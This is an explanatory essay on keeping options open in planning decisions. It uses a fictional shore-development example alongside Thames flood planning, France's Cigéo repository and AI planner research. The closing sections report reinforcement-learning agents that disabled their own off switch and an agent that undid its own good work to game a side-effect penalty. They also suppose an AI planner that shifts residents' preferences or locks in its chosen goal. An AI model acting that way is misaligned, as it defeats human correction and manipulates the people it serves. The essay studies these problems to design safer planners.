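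Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank sets by the freedom they offer, without using anyone's tastes. They proposed three conditions:

1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

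The only ranking that meets all three conditions is by the number of options. The port alone ties with the wetland alone, by the first condition. Adding housing to both means that port and housing tie with wetland and housing, and repeating such steps shows that all sets of the same size tie. Two options rank above one, and adding the same new option to both sets shows that three rank above two.

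Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting principle naive. It implies that a choice between a port with red cranes and a port with blue cranes offers as much freedom as a choice between a port and a wetland. This is an extreme version of the housing officer's trick of splitting one end into three. Foster traces the problem mainly to the first condition. Weaker versions of the other two still lead to counting, although extra options may stop mattering once there are enough of them.

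Counting is sometimes close to Kreps's method. Foster notes that if every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, a version of the taste-based approach by Kenneth Arrow can reduce to counting. The shore example has a similar symmetry, so its values rise steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 as ends are added. If the town instead had a 60% chance of favouring the wetland and a 20% chance of favouring each of the others, that symmetry would disappear. A step that kept only the wetland would be worth 66, more than the 54 for the road, which keeps two ends.

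Foster also describes a cautious method for people who can't agree on probabilities. One set ranks above another only if it is at least as good under every taste people might come to have, and better under some. This method ranks the lease above the road and the road above the quay. But it can't rank the quay against a flood bank that keeps housing and the wetland, because people who came to want a port would prefer the quay.

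Giving weight to both freedom and preferences has proved difficult. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* examines Sen's suggestion that information about preferences could supplement a measure of freedom, and proves that the combined ranking is fully consistent only if people already prefer whatever offers more freedom. Sen's argument is thus a good reason to object when a plan quietly removes an end, but it gives a council little help in deciding how much to spend on an end that nobody expects to want.

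### When tastes adapt to what was built

Kreps's method treats later tastes as independent of the first step. Suppose that ten years after the town builds the quay, most families have someone working at the port and everyone has come to favour it. Residents surveyed would value the port at 90. But if the town had restored the wetland instead, they might have come to love the birds and valued the wetland at 90. If people grow to like whatever they have, every first step will get the top score afterwards, so later satisfaction can't show that the town chose well.

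The philosopher Jon Elster called such tastes *adaptive preferences* in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. Sen describes a disabled person who has grown resigned and content, and takes pleasure in small mercies. A measure of happiness would miss what this person has lost. Sen proposes looking at what people can do, such as move about freely, as well as how they feel. The council could likewise record what residents can no longer do on the shore, whether or not they still mind.

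Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human preferences, and it mostly treats those preferences as fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected one less. This happens mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, as they are for a council that hasn't decided what it wants. People's preferences also depend on how a question is worded. In a well-known experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. So an AI planner that helps residents work out what they want from the shore may partly determine the answer.

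It is unclear whose tastes should count when a plan will change them. Using only people's current tastes would ignore anything they learn later, while using only their later tastes would reward a planner for changing their minds. Kanwal and Tran discuss a proposal by Micah Carroll and colleagues to accept only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every taste. But inaction always passes this test, and following the rule would probably often mean doing nothing. In the shore example, the quay would fail because it is worse than inaction for anyone who favours the wetland.

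Kanwal and Tran would instead let an AI system pursue people's wellbeing within several limits. People should still endorse the results when they look back. The system shouldn't shift their preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline, and it shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what people want, it should favour keeping their options open.

The quay would pass the endorsement test, since everyone likes the port by year ten. The limit on influence might catch the problem. If a third of residents would favour the port after the lease but 80% would after the quay, the quay has shifted opinion by about 47 percentage points. Someone would still have to estimate what residents would have wanted without the quay and decide how large a shift is too large. Kanwal and Tran leave these questions open, and their paper is a mathematical sketch with no experiments.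 They also acknowledge that limiting influence can do harm where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

The town can at least survey residents before it announces a favourite. It can also test whether people have lost interest in an end or merely given up on it. If the town offers a few cheap moorings and the old fishing crews come back, they had probably given up. If the crews could return easily but prefer their new jobs, their tastes may really have changed. This test works only while a harbour is still possible.

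### Reasons to remove an option on purpose

Sometimes the council can predict how tastes will change. In a 1976 paper on changing tastes, the economist Peter Hammond used the example of a potential addict who would like to try a drug and then stop, but who will no longer want to stop after starting. A naive chooser starts and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never starts.

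The council could face a similar choice. Suppose it now values a small port with a wetland beside it at 90, a wetland alone at 70, and a port covering the whole shore at 30. If it builds the small port, the people who work there will want it to grow, and a later council will agree. A council that doesn't foresee this ends up with 30, while one that does will restore the wetland instead and get 70. But if the council could first give a conservation trust a permanent veto over building on half the shore, it could build the small port and get 90. It would be better off with fewer options, contrary to Kreps's assumption that a larger set is never worse.

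Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2001 how an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. In their model, each option x has a lasting value u(x) and a momentary pull v(x), and a set is worth

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x)

Suppose a casino operator keeps offering to buy the shore. The wetland has a lasting value of 90 and no momentary pull. The casino has a lasting value of 20 and a pull of 50, because the operator is offering cash in an election year. If the wetland is the only option, the set of options is worth 90. If the casino is also possible, the council still chooses the wetland, since 90 is more than the casino's combined 70, but the set is worth only 90 − 50 = 40 because the council has to resist the casino's pull. If the pull rises to 80, the council chooses the casino and the set is worth 20. In both cases, the council would do better to rule out the casino beforehand.

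Influencing other people's behaviour can also be a reason to give up an option. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by making themselves unable to concede. Suppose a large employer threatens to leave unless the town sells it the shore. The threat may work as long as the council has the power to sell, but the employer has nothing to gain by making it if the trust's veto prevents a sale.

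A person can want both flexibility and limits on their own future choices. The model of Dekel and colleagues allows for people who prefer more options in some circumstances and fewer in others. In 2006, Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos modelled people who don't yet know their future needs but expect to be tempted to overspend. The best arrangement always included a minimum level of saving, and under some conditions no other restriction was needed. The town could similarly require that a fixed share of the shore remain unbuilt and let later councils decide what to do with the rest.

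A council may call an end a temptation merely because it dislikes it, and bind its successors for no good reason. It can use the same table of tastes to check how much a ban would reduce the lease's value. Suppose it fears that a corrupt successor will use a housing scheme to hand the shore to a friend, leaving residents with nothing. A ban on housing would reduce the lease's value from 90 to 70, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a deal were above 22%. Requiring any sale to go to open auction might prevent most corrupt deals while still allowing housing. Banning the oil terminal would not reduce the lease's value, because the town wouldn't choose it under any of the tastes in the table.

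## Redesigning a plan so that its first steps can be revised

The council can often redesign the first step so that the town makes a start and can still turn back, instead of building the quay wall as drawn or putting everything off with a lease. This helps most when the town would learn nothing just by waiting, since the lease would then only postpone the same gamble.

### A removable jetty

Suppose the shipping line won't consider the town until it can land cargo there. In this case, as the earlier calculation showed, building the quay now is worth 50 million, and waiting five years and then building is worth 45 million. The town could instead put up a jetty on piles, which leaves the mud in place. Building, running and removing it costs 10 million in all, and after five years the town knows whether the line will come. The town then builds the quay only if there is demand for it. In millions,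 the plan is worth:

0.9 × (½ × 200 + ½ × 0) − 10 = 80

That is 30 more than building the quay at once, so the jetty would still be worthwhile at any cost below 40. If the jetty settled the question in one year instead of five, the plan would be worth 88.

The calculation assumes that the jetty will correctly show whether a line would use a full quay, but it may be too small to do so. Suppose a line that would use the quay has only an even chance of using the jetty. The town would then miss half of the good outcomes, and the plan would be worth 35, less than building straight away. The plan is worth more than building now only if such a line would use the jetty more than two times in three. A pilot can also mislead in the other direction, for instance if the line uses a jetty with no harbour fees and leaves when the town starts charging. Before approving a pilot, the council should ask what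 result would stop the project and how often a good project would produce that result anyway.

Planners can't answer every question with a pilot. For example, they can't learn from a jetty on piles how a solid wall would shift the currents along the coast, because that shift happens only with a full-size wall.

### What flexibility costs

There are several other ways to make a first step easier to revise:

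| Change to the plan | On the shore | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the steps | survey the creeks before digging | some delay | everything else depends on the irreversible step |
| Run a pilot | removable jetty | the pilot and the delay | the pilot is too small or too short |
| Build in stages | half the quay first | a higher total bill | half the project is useless |
| Pay for a convertible design | road with drains that lift out | a premium now | something else has closed the end |
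| Set an expiry date | five-year lease | tenants invest less | renewal becomes routine |
| Fix triggers in advance | raise the flood bank at a set sea level | monitoring | the work takes longer than the warning allows |

Reordering the steps is usually the cheapest way to redesign a plan, so a planner should try it first. For example, a survey costs a town the same before or after it digs, but the results can inform the decision to dig only if the survey comes first.

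Building in stages tends to make the finished project more expensive. Suppose the town can build the quay in two halves for 60 each, 20% more than building it all at once. The first half is enough to find out whether the line will come, and earns half the income if it does. The town builds the second half five years later, but only if the line has come. The staged plan is worth −60 + ½ × [150 + 0.9 × (150 − 60)], or 55.5, slightly more than the 50 from building everything now. It remains worth more until the two halves together cost about 28% more than building all at once. A council that compared only the construction bills, 120 against 100, would reject it. Staging is still much worse than the jetty here, because the town risks 60 instead of 10 and digs up half the mud before it knows whether the line will come.

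A convertible design is like insurance. Suppose that by year five the town might come to value the wetland at 30 more than what the road serves. Removing an ordinary road and its drains would cost 40, so the town would keep the road even if it changed its mind. A road with a removable bed and drains costs 3 more to build, but only 10 to take away. If the town changed its mind, it would then gain 20, or 18 after discounting. The extra 3 is therefore worth paying if the chance of a change of mind is above one in six.

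At that threshold, there is a five-in-six chance that the town would never use the feature. So a right to reverse can be worth having even if nobody ever uses it, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. But if the council thinks there is only a 2% chance that the town will want the wetland, it should build the ordinary road. It should also check that removing the road would be enough to restore the wetland, because removable drains don't help if the seed bank dries out and dies while they are in the ground.

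### Least-commitment planning

Early AI researchers built planning programs that put off ordering their steps, because a program that fixes the order too soon often has to discard the plan and start again. Earl Sacerdoti's program NOAH, from 1975, ordered steps only when there was a reason to. When the goal was to paint a ceiling and a ladder, it first left the order of the two jobs open. As it worked out the details, it detected a conflict, because the painter has to climb the ladder to reach the ceiling and can't climb it while it is wet. NOAH then put the ceiling first.

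Mark Stefik's MOLGEN (1981), which planned genetics experiments, also postponed the choice of materials. Its plan could call for a bacterium without naming one. MOLGEN then collected requirements, such as that a particular antibiotic must kill the bacterium, until few candidates remained. When the requirements didn't settle a choice, MOLGEN had to guess, and sometimes had to undo the guess later.

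Daniel Weld's 1994 introduction to *least-commitment planning* explains the method that grew out of this work. The program records the purpose of each step as a *causal link*, in which step A makes something true that step B needs. If another step could undo that condition, the program places that step before A or after B. Otherwise it leaves the order open. On the shore, the creek survey needs an undisturbed mudflat, which digging would destroy, so the survey has to come first. The survey and the crane design don't affect each other, so they can happen in either order.

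These programs postponed choices only while they were writing the plan. The finished plan usually served a single goal, and carrying it out could still close off every other end. But where several orders would work, a council can pick the one that puts the step that is hardest to undo last. A numbered list doesn't show which steps could be reordered, so a council that gets one from an AI planner can ask which earlier steps each one depends on, and move any irreversible step later if it doesn't have to come early.

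Postponing choices has drawbacks in software too, because checking a half-specified plan takes a lot of computation. By about 2000, programs that searched through fully ordered plans were faster on most test problems.

### Decision points on the Thames

Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for protecting London from tidal floods, combines several of these methods. The city's main defence is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that the agency closes when a high tide would overtop the walls upstream. The plan sets future dates for raising the walls and for choosing what will replace or supplement the barrier.

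*An adaptation pathway in action* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021) describes how the planners began with many options and dropped those that wouldn't control flooding, cost too much, or did unacceptable harm to nature or shipping. It compares the four that remained. London could improve the existing barrier, improve it and add areas to store floodwater, build a new barrier, or build one with locks. A barrier with locks could close for ordinary high tides as well as storms, so London wouldn't need to raise the walls upstream. Each option is the end of a *pathway*, a sequence of actions with points at which planners can still switch to another pathway.

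The present timetable comes from the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* and its companion page, *What needs to be done across the estuary*:

| By | What is due |
|---|---|
| 2030 | a plan for raising the walls, and councils' proposals for their riversides |
| 2040 | higher defences downstream of the barrier, and the choice among the four options |
| 2050 | higher defences upstream |
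| 2070 | the chosen option in operation |
| 2100 | further upgrades to other defences |

The Environment Agency measures changes in the Thames estuary every five years and updates its plan every ten. In the meantime, it also has to protect the later options. Until 2035, according to its *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*, this work includes safeguarding land that future defences will need. This part of the burden of keeping the plan flexible is easy to overlook because it falls on people who might have built something else on that land.

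The first full review shows how the triggers work. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the agency moved the deadline for raising upstream defences from 2065 to 2050 and the barrier decision from 2050 to 2040. The agency was having to close the barrier more often, and higher walls upstream would let it stay open on more tides. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) says that the sea was rising at the rate the original plan assumed, which gave no reason to change the 2070 replacement date. If the agency had watched only the sea level, it might have kept the 2065 deadline.

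A trigger also has to allow for the time the work takes. Suppose the town's flood bank will be too low once the sea has risen 30 cm, the sea is rising 1 cm a year, and raising the bank takes ten years. The town has to decide by the time the rise reaches 20 cm. If the sea then starts rising twice as fast, the work will finish five years late. The Thames plan now allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, up from 20. That is safer, but it gives the agency ten fewer years to learn before it chooses.

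The agency says that all four options remain open, but they may not stay equally attractive. Upstream owners now have to raise their walls 20 years before a new barrier is due. Once they have paid for that, a barrier with locks loses one of its main advantages, which was to make the work unnecessary. So far, the review is good evidence that the agency will change its dates in response to measurements. It faces a harder decision in 2040, when it has to give up three of the four options.

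### Cigéo, a repository that must stay reversible

France plans to bury its most dangerous radioactive waste 500 metres down in a layer of clay near Bure, in the east of the country. The repository, called Cigéo, would hold about 83,000 cubic metres. France intends to leave the waste there for good, but the law requires the repository to stay reversible for at least a century.

The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi précisant les modalités de création d'une installation de stockage* (2016), which parliament passed in July 2016, defines reversibility as the capacity of successive generations either to go on building and operating the repository in sections, or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Gradual construction, adaptable design and flexible operation are meant to provide this capacity. It includes being able to retrieve waste packages, but only for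 a period that fits the strategy for operating and closing the site. The creation licence will set the minimum period of reversibility, which can't be less than 100 years.

The law also divides the project into stages. Operation has to begin with a pilot phase in which every package is easy to retrieve and the operator, the national waste agency Andra, tests retrieval. Andra then reports on the results, expert bodies and a parliamentary office assess them, and the government presents a bill on the terms of reversibility, according to *Les revues de réversibilité* (2026) by Anccli, the association of local committees that monitor nuclear sites. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023) explains that full operation can follow only if parliament votes to continue. Andra must also review reversibility at least every five years, and only another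 law can authorise final closure.

Licensing reached a late stage in 2026, but Andra doesn't yet have permission to build:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Andra applies for the creation licence |
| November 2025 | the nuclear safety authority, ASNR, gives its opinion |
| May to July 2026 | public inquiry |
| September 2026 | the inquiry commission gives a favourable opinion |
| 2027 or 2028 | possible creation decree, with work starting from 2028 |
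| about 2050 | first radioactive packages, in the pilot phase |
| from 2080 | first high-level waste |
| about 2150 | end of operation |

ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025) found the safety case mature enough for a creation licence, though Andra still has to supply more evidence on fire, explosions and the seals. It also noted that any increase in the site's maximum capacity would need a new licence. Contributions to the public inquiry were almost evenly divided, with 1,528 in favour and 1,548 against, according to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) reported the commission's favourable opinion on 14 September. La Gazette France describes the opinion's two reservations: Parliament should receive the five-yearly reversibility reviews, and the pilot phase should take no more than 6,000 packages in a restricted underground area.

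The official cost of Cigéo is €33.4 billion, or €37 billion with taxes, according to NucNet's *Regulator ASNR continuing review of construction licence application*. The 2016 estimate was €25 billion, but Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires* notes that it used 2012 prices, while the new one uses 2025 prices. The companies and agencies that produce the waste pay for the project. EDF's *Ministerial order assessing the industrial reference cost of the Cigéo project* says that the government will update the estimate at key stages, including the end of the pilot phase.

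Amblard and Salmon (2026), a deputy and a senator who assessed Cigéo for parliament in June, show in *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* why the project will become less reversible over time, whatever the law requires. The clay squeezes the tunnels that hold the waste, and the packages corrode. Operators will close the site gradually, and each closure makes retrieval harder and more expensive. But closure also makes the site safer, because the clay can then contain the waste without pumps, fans or staff. Keeping the waste retrievable is expensive and prolongs the period in which a fire or a dropped package is possible, and every retrieval would expose workers to some radiation.

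The law doesn't limit the cost or duration of retrieval, so a future government could have the right to reverse the burial but be unable to afford it. Retrieval also requires somewhere else to put the waste. France has set the alternatives to deep burial aside, and the inquiry commission recommended continuing research on long-term storage. Without that research, the people who inherit Cigéo could take the packages out but would have no better place for them.

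The pilot also comes late. The initial construction costs €9.7 billion, about 29% of the total before tax, and Andra will have spent most of it before the first radioactive package goes underground. Parliament votes after that. It can still refuse, and most of the waste will still be on the surface, but by then a finished repository will look cheap compared with any alternative that has not been started. Amblard and Salmon propose an extra assessment in about 2040, before the pilot phase opens. That would help, though work will already have been under way for a decade. The creation decree, which could come as early as next year, commits the most money.

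### Intelsat's interim agreements

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Five years later, its members started negotiating definitive agreements, which came into force after another four years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay on steering the long-term future, presents Intelsat as a successful case of an explicitly temporary commitment and says that its temporary status helped bring in countries other than the United States.

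Those countries had reason to hesitate, because Comsat, the American company that managed the system, began with about 61% of the votes. The definitive agreements capped any member's vote at 40% and moved management to Intelsat's own staff. The other members got satellites early and gained a fairer share of control once they had more experience and more traffic to bargain with.

The interim agreements, however, had no fixed end date. They set 1970 as the target for replacing them, but stayed in force until the new ones took over in 1973. This avoided a gap in service, but it also favoured whoever preferred the existing terms, since stalling the talks would have kept those terms in force. A fixed end date would have put more pressure on the United States, but risked leaving working satellites with no agreement on who ran them. One case can't show how often such renegotiations succeed. Forethought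 offers its proposals as ideas that need more research.

### When temporary arrangements become permanent

Forethought also quotes a 1789 letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". To the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike, Jefferson replied that factions, bribery and unequal representation can block a repeal that most people want. With an expiry date, a law's supporters have to win a vote to keep it, instead of its opponents having to win one to repeal it.

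An expiry date doesn't guarantee that anyone will reconsider a measure. Britain's income tax lapses every April unless parliament renews it, and parliament has renewed it since 1842. Permanence is sometimes the right result, and the arrangement has failed only if the town keeps something it would not choose again. Paris kept the Eiffel Tower, which had a 20-year permit, partly because it had become useful for radio.

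The jetty could fail in this way. By year five, a few firms might depend on it, and the officials who ran it might want a quay whether or not the shipping line had come. If the town were certain to build the quay regardless of the pilot's result, the plan would be worth 35 instead of 80, because the town would have paid 10 for information it would ignore. The pilot is still better than building now as long as the chance that the town ignores a bad result is below two-thirds.

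Expiry dates also discourage useful investment. A boat shed that costs 10 and earns 1.5 a year takes almost seven years to recover its cost, so a tenant with a five-year lease won't build it. The town could offer a longer lease, or agree now to buy the shed at a set price when the lease ends. Buying the shed would cost the town money, but the lease would still end after five years.

The council has the most power to make a removal date binding before the jetty opens, when nobody depends on it yet. It can put the removal money in a separate account and sign the demolition contract alongside the construction contract. It can also publish the amount of cargo below which the jetty will be demolished, and give the final decision to people who don't run it. If an AI agent manages the project, its authority to spend can expire on the removal date. The firms that use the jetty should have that date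 in their contracts, so that they don't buy cranes that need ten years to pay for themselves.

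## Designing AI planners that keep other ends within reach

So far the council has been repairing plans it was given, but developers can also change how an AI planner chooses its first step. They can make the planner look further ahead, or give it a reason to preserve ends that nobody asked it to pursue. Looking further ahead helps the planner reach the end in its brief, but does little to protect a wetland that isn't in the brief.

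### How language-model planners choose a first step

A language model often works through a task one step at a time, taking whichever action looks best at that point. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how often this leads to a bad first step. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network that links, for example, a film to its director and the director to a birthplace. Each agent's section of the network contained at least one route to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure.

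The researchers labelled a first move a *trap* if it ranked among the most attractive moves but left the answer out of reach or much further away. Every question had a first move that led to the answer. They compared four ways of choosing a move. The step-by-step agent took the move with the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight best partial routes, but ranked them by the same immediate scores. Lookahead simulated two steps for each possible move before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulated 16 routes of up to three steps, scored each route as a whole, and used those scores to re-rate the first move. It then took one step and planned again.

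| Result | Step by step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Keeping more routes made the first step worse, probably because a trap's high immediate score stays in the running total. The researchers also forced the agents' first moves. All the methods they compared did equally well after a correct first move, and all failed after a trap. The failures partly follow from how the researchers built the traps, which put the answer out of reach. The equal performance after a correct move is more informative, because it suggests that most of the difference between the methods came from the first step.

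Wang and colleagues also proved, with a two-move example, that choosing by immediate scores can go arbitrarily wrong. Suppose the quay scores higher than the lease today, but only the lease leads to a later reward. A planner that goes by today's score builds the quay and misses the reward, however large it is. Beam search has the same weakness, because enough high-scoring dead ends will push the good route off its list. A planner that simulates what follows each move finds the later reward only if that reward is close enough. If a plan has H steps and the planner looks k steps ahead, it can lose the largest single reward (H − 1)/(k + 1) times, rounded down. With 20 yearly steps and five years of lookahead, that is three times. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often real plans go wrong this way.

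FLARE raised average accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points over step-by-step choice on each of three sets of questions. In five of six comparisons, a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, did better with FLARE than the much stronger GPT-4o did choosing step by step. It is less clear how much FLARE gains from committing to only one step at a time. The closest thing to a test of this used simulated household tasks. A step-by-step agent succeeded on 61.3% of them, a search that looked ahead and then committed to its whole plan on 73.5%, and FLARE on 77.8%. FLARE's lead over that search is about nine tasks in 200, which could be chance. An agent that had learned from practice on such tasks did almost as well as FLARE, at 77.4%.

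The trap experiments used LLaMA 3.1 8B by default, in an artificial world where the agent could see every possible move. Today's best agents complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which they probably couldn't do if half their first steps were traps. The experiments' percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the proofs still apply to any planner that judges a first step by how it looks at the time.

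### Foresight serves the goal in the brief

Every question in those experiments had a right answer, and a trap was a step that led away from it. If the town's planner has settled on the freight port, the quay wall isn't a trap for that goal. A planner with perfect foresight would build the wall first, and the wetland would disappear in year one because the planner's score didn't include it.

Better foresight could even lead a planner to close off more of the other ends. A planner that looks further ahead might predict that a later council could abandon the port, and propose a 30-year contract with the shipping line to prevent that. Replanning after every step doesn't help much either if one of the steps is hard to undo, such as building a wall.

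To protect ends that people might choose later, developers have to change the planner's objective. AI safety researchers approached this through household examples, such as a robot that has to carry a box across a room and should avoid breaking a vase on the way, even though its instructions don't mention the vase. They call this the *side effects problem*. Nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't break, so the researchers looked for a general rule.

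### Penalties for closing off other ends

Most of this work used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *side-effect penalty* is a term in the agent's objective that lowers its score for reducing what can still be achieved. The simplest kind applies when the agent makes its starting point unreachable. This penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because either prevents a return to the starting point.

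Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β is a weight and

d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(s′, s) − R(sₜ, s), 0)

Here sₜ is the present state, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the designers compare it with. R(x, y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the *discounted* version, R shrinks with every step needed to get there. In the *undiscounted* version, R is the chance of ever getting there. The formula ignores negative differences, so if an agent makes one state harder to reach, it can't compensate by making another easier to reach.

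They tested this in *gridworlds*, small grids of squares like a game board. In one, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Either push makes the exact starting position unreachable, so an agent with the simple penalty took the short route. With relative reachability, the agent learned to take the longer route.

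Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals that the agent could pursue instead of states it could reach. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and charges it for any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty for action a = the sum, over auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The designers divide the penalty by the total for doing nothing, so the units don't matter. They then multiply the result by a weight λ and subtract it from the reward.

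Five random auxiliary goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues explain this by a correlation between goals. If a robot breaks a factory's equipment, for example, almost anything becomes harder to make there. That assumption is less reliable on the shore, where drains make it easier to build housing but harder to keep a wetland. A handful of random goals might not include any that depend on the wetland.

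This formula penalizes an agent even for getting better at something, because a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling its own off switch, which makes it better able to pursue every goal. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues that compared the agent's actions with never having acted, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But the same rule would penalize the town's planner for making a fishing harbour easier to build, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can hinder useful change. It also doesn't always work, since the simplest agent that Turner and colleagues tested still disabled its switch because the effect came slightly later than the penalty could detect.

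### Tests in a larger world

Gridworlds have a few dozen states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread. The paper suggested that penalties such as attainable utility preservation needed more research before they would work in worlds this large and changeable.

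Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried it with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The agents earned reward for creating or removing cells of particular colours. Nothing in their reward mentioned green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agents disturbed them. The table compares the method with an ordinary agent:

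| Task | Side effects, compared with ordinary agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | lower |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |

A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting grid, led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks where nothing changed on its own. With this penalty, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward in the task where new cells kept appearing. Attainable utility preservation worked on that task, but its results varied a good deal, and the agent stopped moving when its penalty was weighted too heavily. The penalty also shapes only the agent's final behaviour, so the agent can still do serious damage while learning.

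### Rewarding the agent for keeping later tasks possible

Side effects matter largely because people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, built a method directly on this idea. While the agent does its present task, it earns a bonus for keeping possible later tasks within reach. In a world without chance events, and leaving out a factor for whether the present task is finished, the bonus is

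β × the sum, over later tasks i, of F(i) × γ^max(nᵢ, nᵢ′)

F(i) is the probability of task i, nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from where it is now, and nᵢ′ is the number it would need from the baseline. Since γ is slightly below 1, the bonus shrinks as the number of steps grows. The bonus uses the larger of nᵢ and nᵢ′, so the agent gets no credit for making a task easier than it would have been from the baseline.

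A test set in a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant shows why the last detail matters. If a dish reaches the end of the belt, a customer eats it, and nobody can use it for a later task. The agent took the sushi off the belt when it had no baseline, but left it there when it had one. The researchers proved that in a world without chance events, an agent that receives only this bonus has no reason to depart from the default course.

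Other puzzles required the agent to collect coins without getting boxes stuck. Collecting a coin can't be undone, so an agent penalized for irreversible actions lost its bonus once it collected one, and it got both boxes stuck. The future-tasks agent got neither stuck. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An approximate version got about one box stuck on average, while the other agents got all three stuck.

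Krakovna and colleagues gave every possible final state the same probability, but suggested that designers could learn the probabilities from people. A planner for the town would base them on the council's list of acceptable ends.

### What would a penalty do to the quay wall?

Suppose the town's planner uses relative reachability, counts only the council's five ends, and checks only whether each can still be reached. All five are open at the start and would stay open if the town did nothing. The quay closes three, so its penalty is 3/5, or 0.6. The road's penalty is 0.2 and the lease's is 0. Under these conditions, the penalty is one minus the robustness ratio, so anyone who can change the ratio by splitting or merging entries on the list can also change the penalty.

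The original formula averages over every state of the world, which would make the problem worse. The number of states that include a wetland depends on how much detail a programmer uses to describe the birds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, since people care about some much more than others.

The quay is worth 50 million and the lease breaks even, so the planner prefers the quay as long as 50 − 0.6β is above zero. It switches to the lease only if β is more than about 83, or about 17 million for each of the five ends. If a council would pay 10 million to keep each end open, β is 50 and its planner would build the quay.

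Suppose the road is worth 20. The planner then chooses the quay if β is below 75, the road if β is between 75 and 100, and the lease if β is above 100. A fairly small change in β can therefore decide whether the town gets a port or an empty shore. In their experiments, the researchers found good weights by trying several and keeping one that worked. The town can't do that, but it can have the planner show the values of β at which its recommendation changes.

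A penalty is also a rough substitute for working out what the town would gain by waiting. In the earlier example with the shipping line, waiting was worth 90 and building now was worth 50, without any penalty. If the planner has already made that calculation for every end, a penalty would count the same losses twice. A penalty makes more sense for ends whose value nobody can estimate yet.

### Why the baseline matters

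An agent's incentives depend heavily on what its designers use for comparison:

| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was at first | it resists changes that it didn't cause |
| Inaction | the world if it had never acted | it undoes good work |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped its latest action | it ignores harm already on the way |

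Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with relative reachability took the customer's sushi when the penalty used a starting-state baseline. An inaction baseline solved that but caused a different problem in another test, where the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Under some versions of the penalty, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put it back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counted as a side effect.

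A stepwise baseline removes this incentive, because the agent is penalised for each action only once. Krakovna and colleagues later gave an example where it fails. An agent has to leave a house to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. In 2020 they therefore recommended comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, although their earlier paper had favoured the stepwise comparison.

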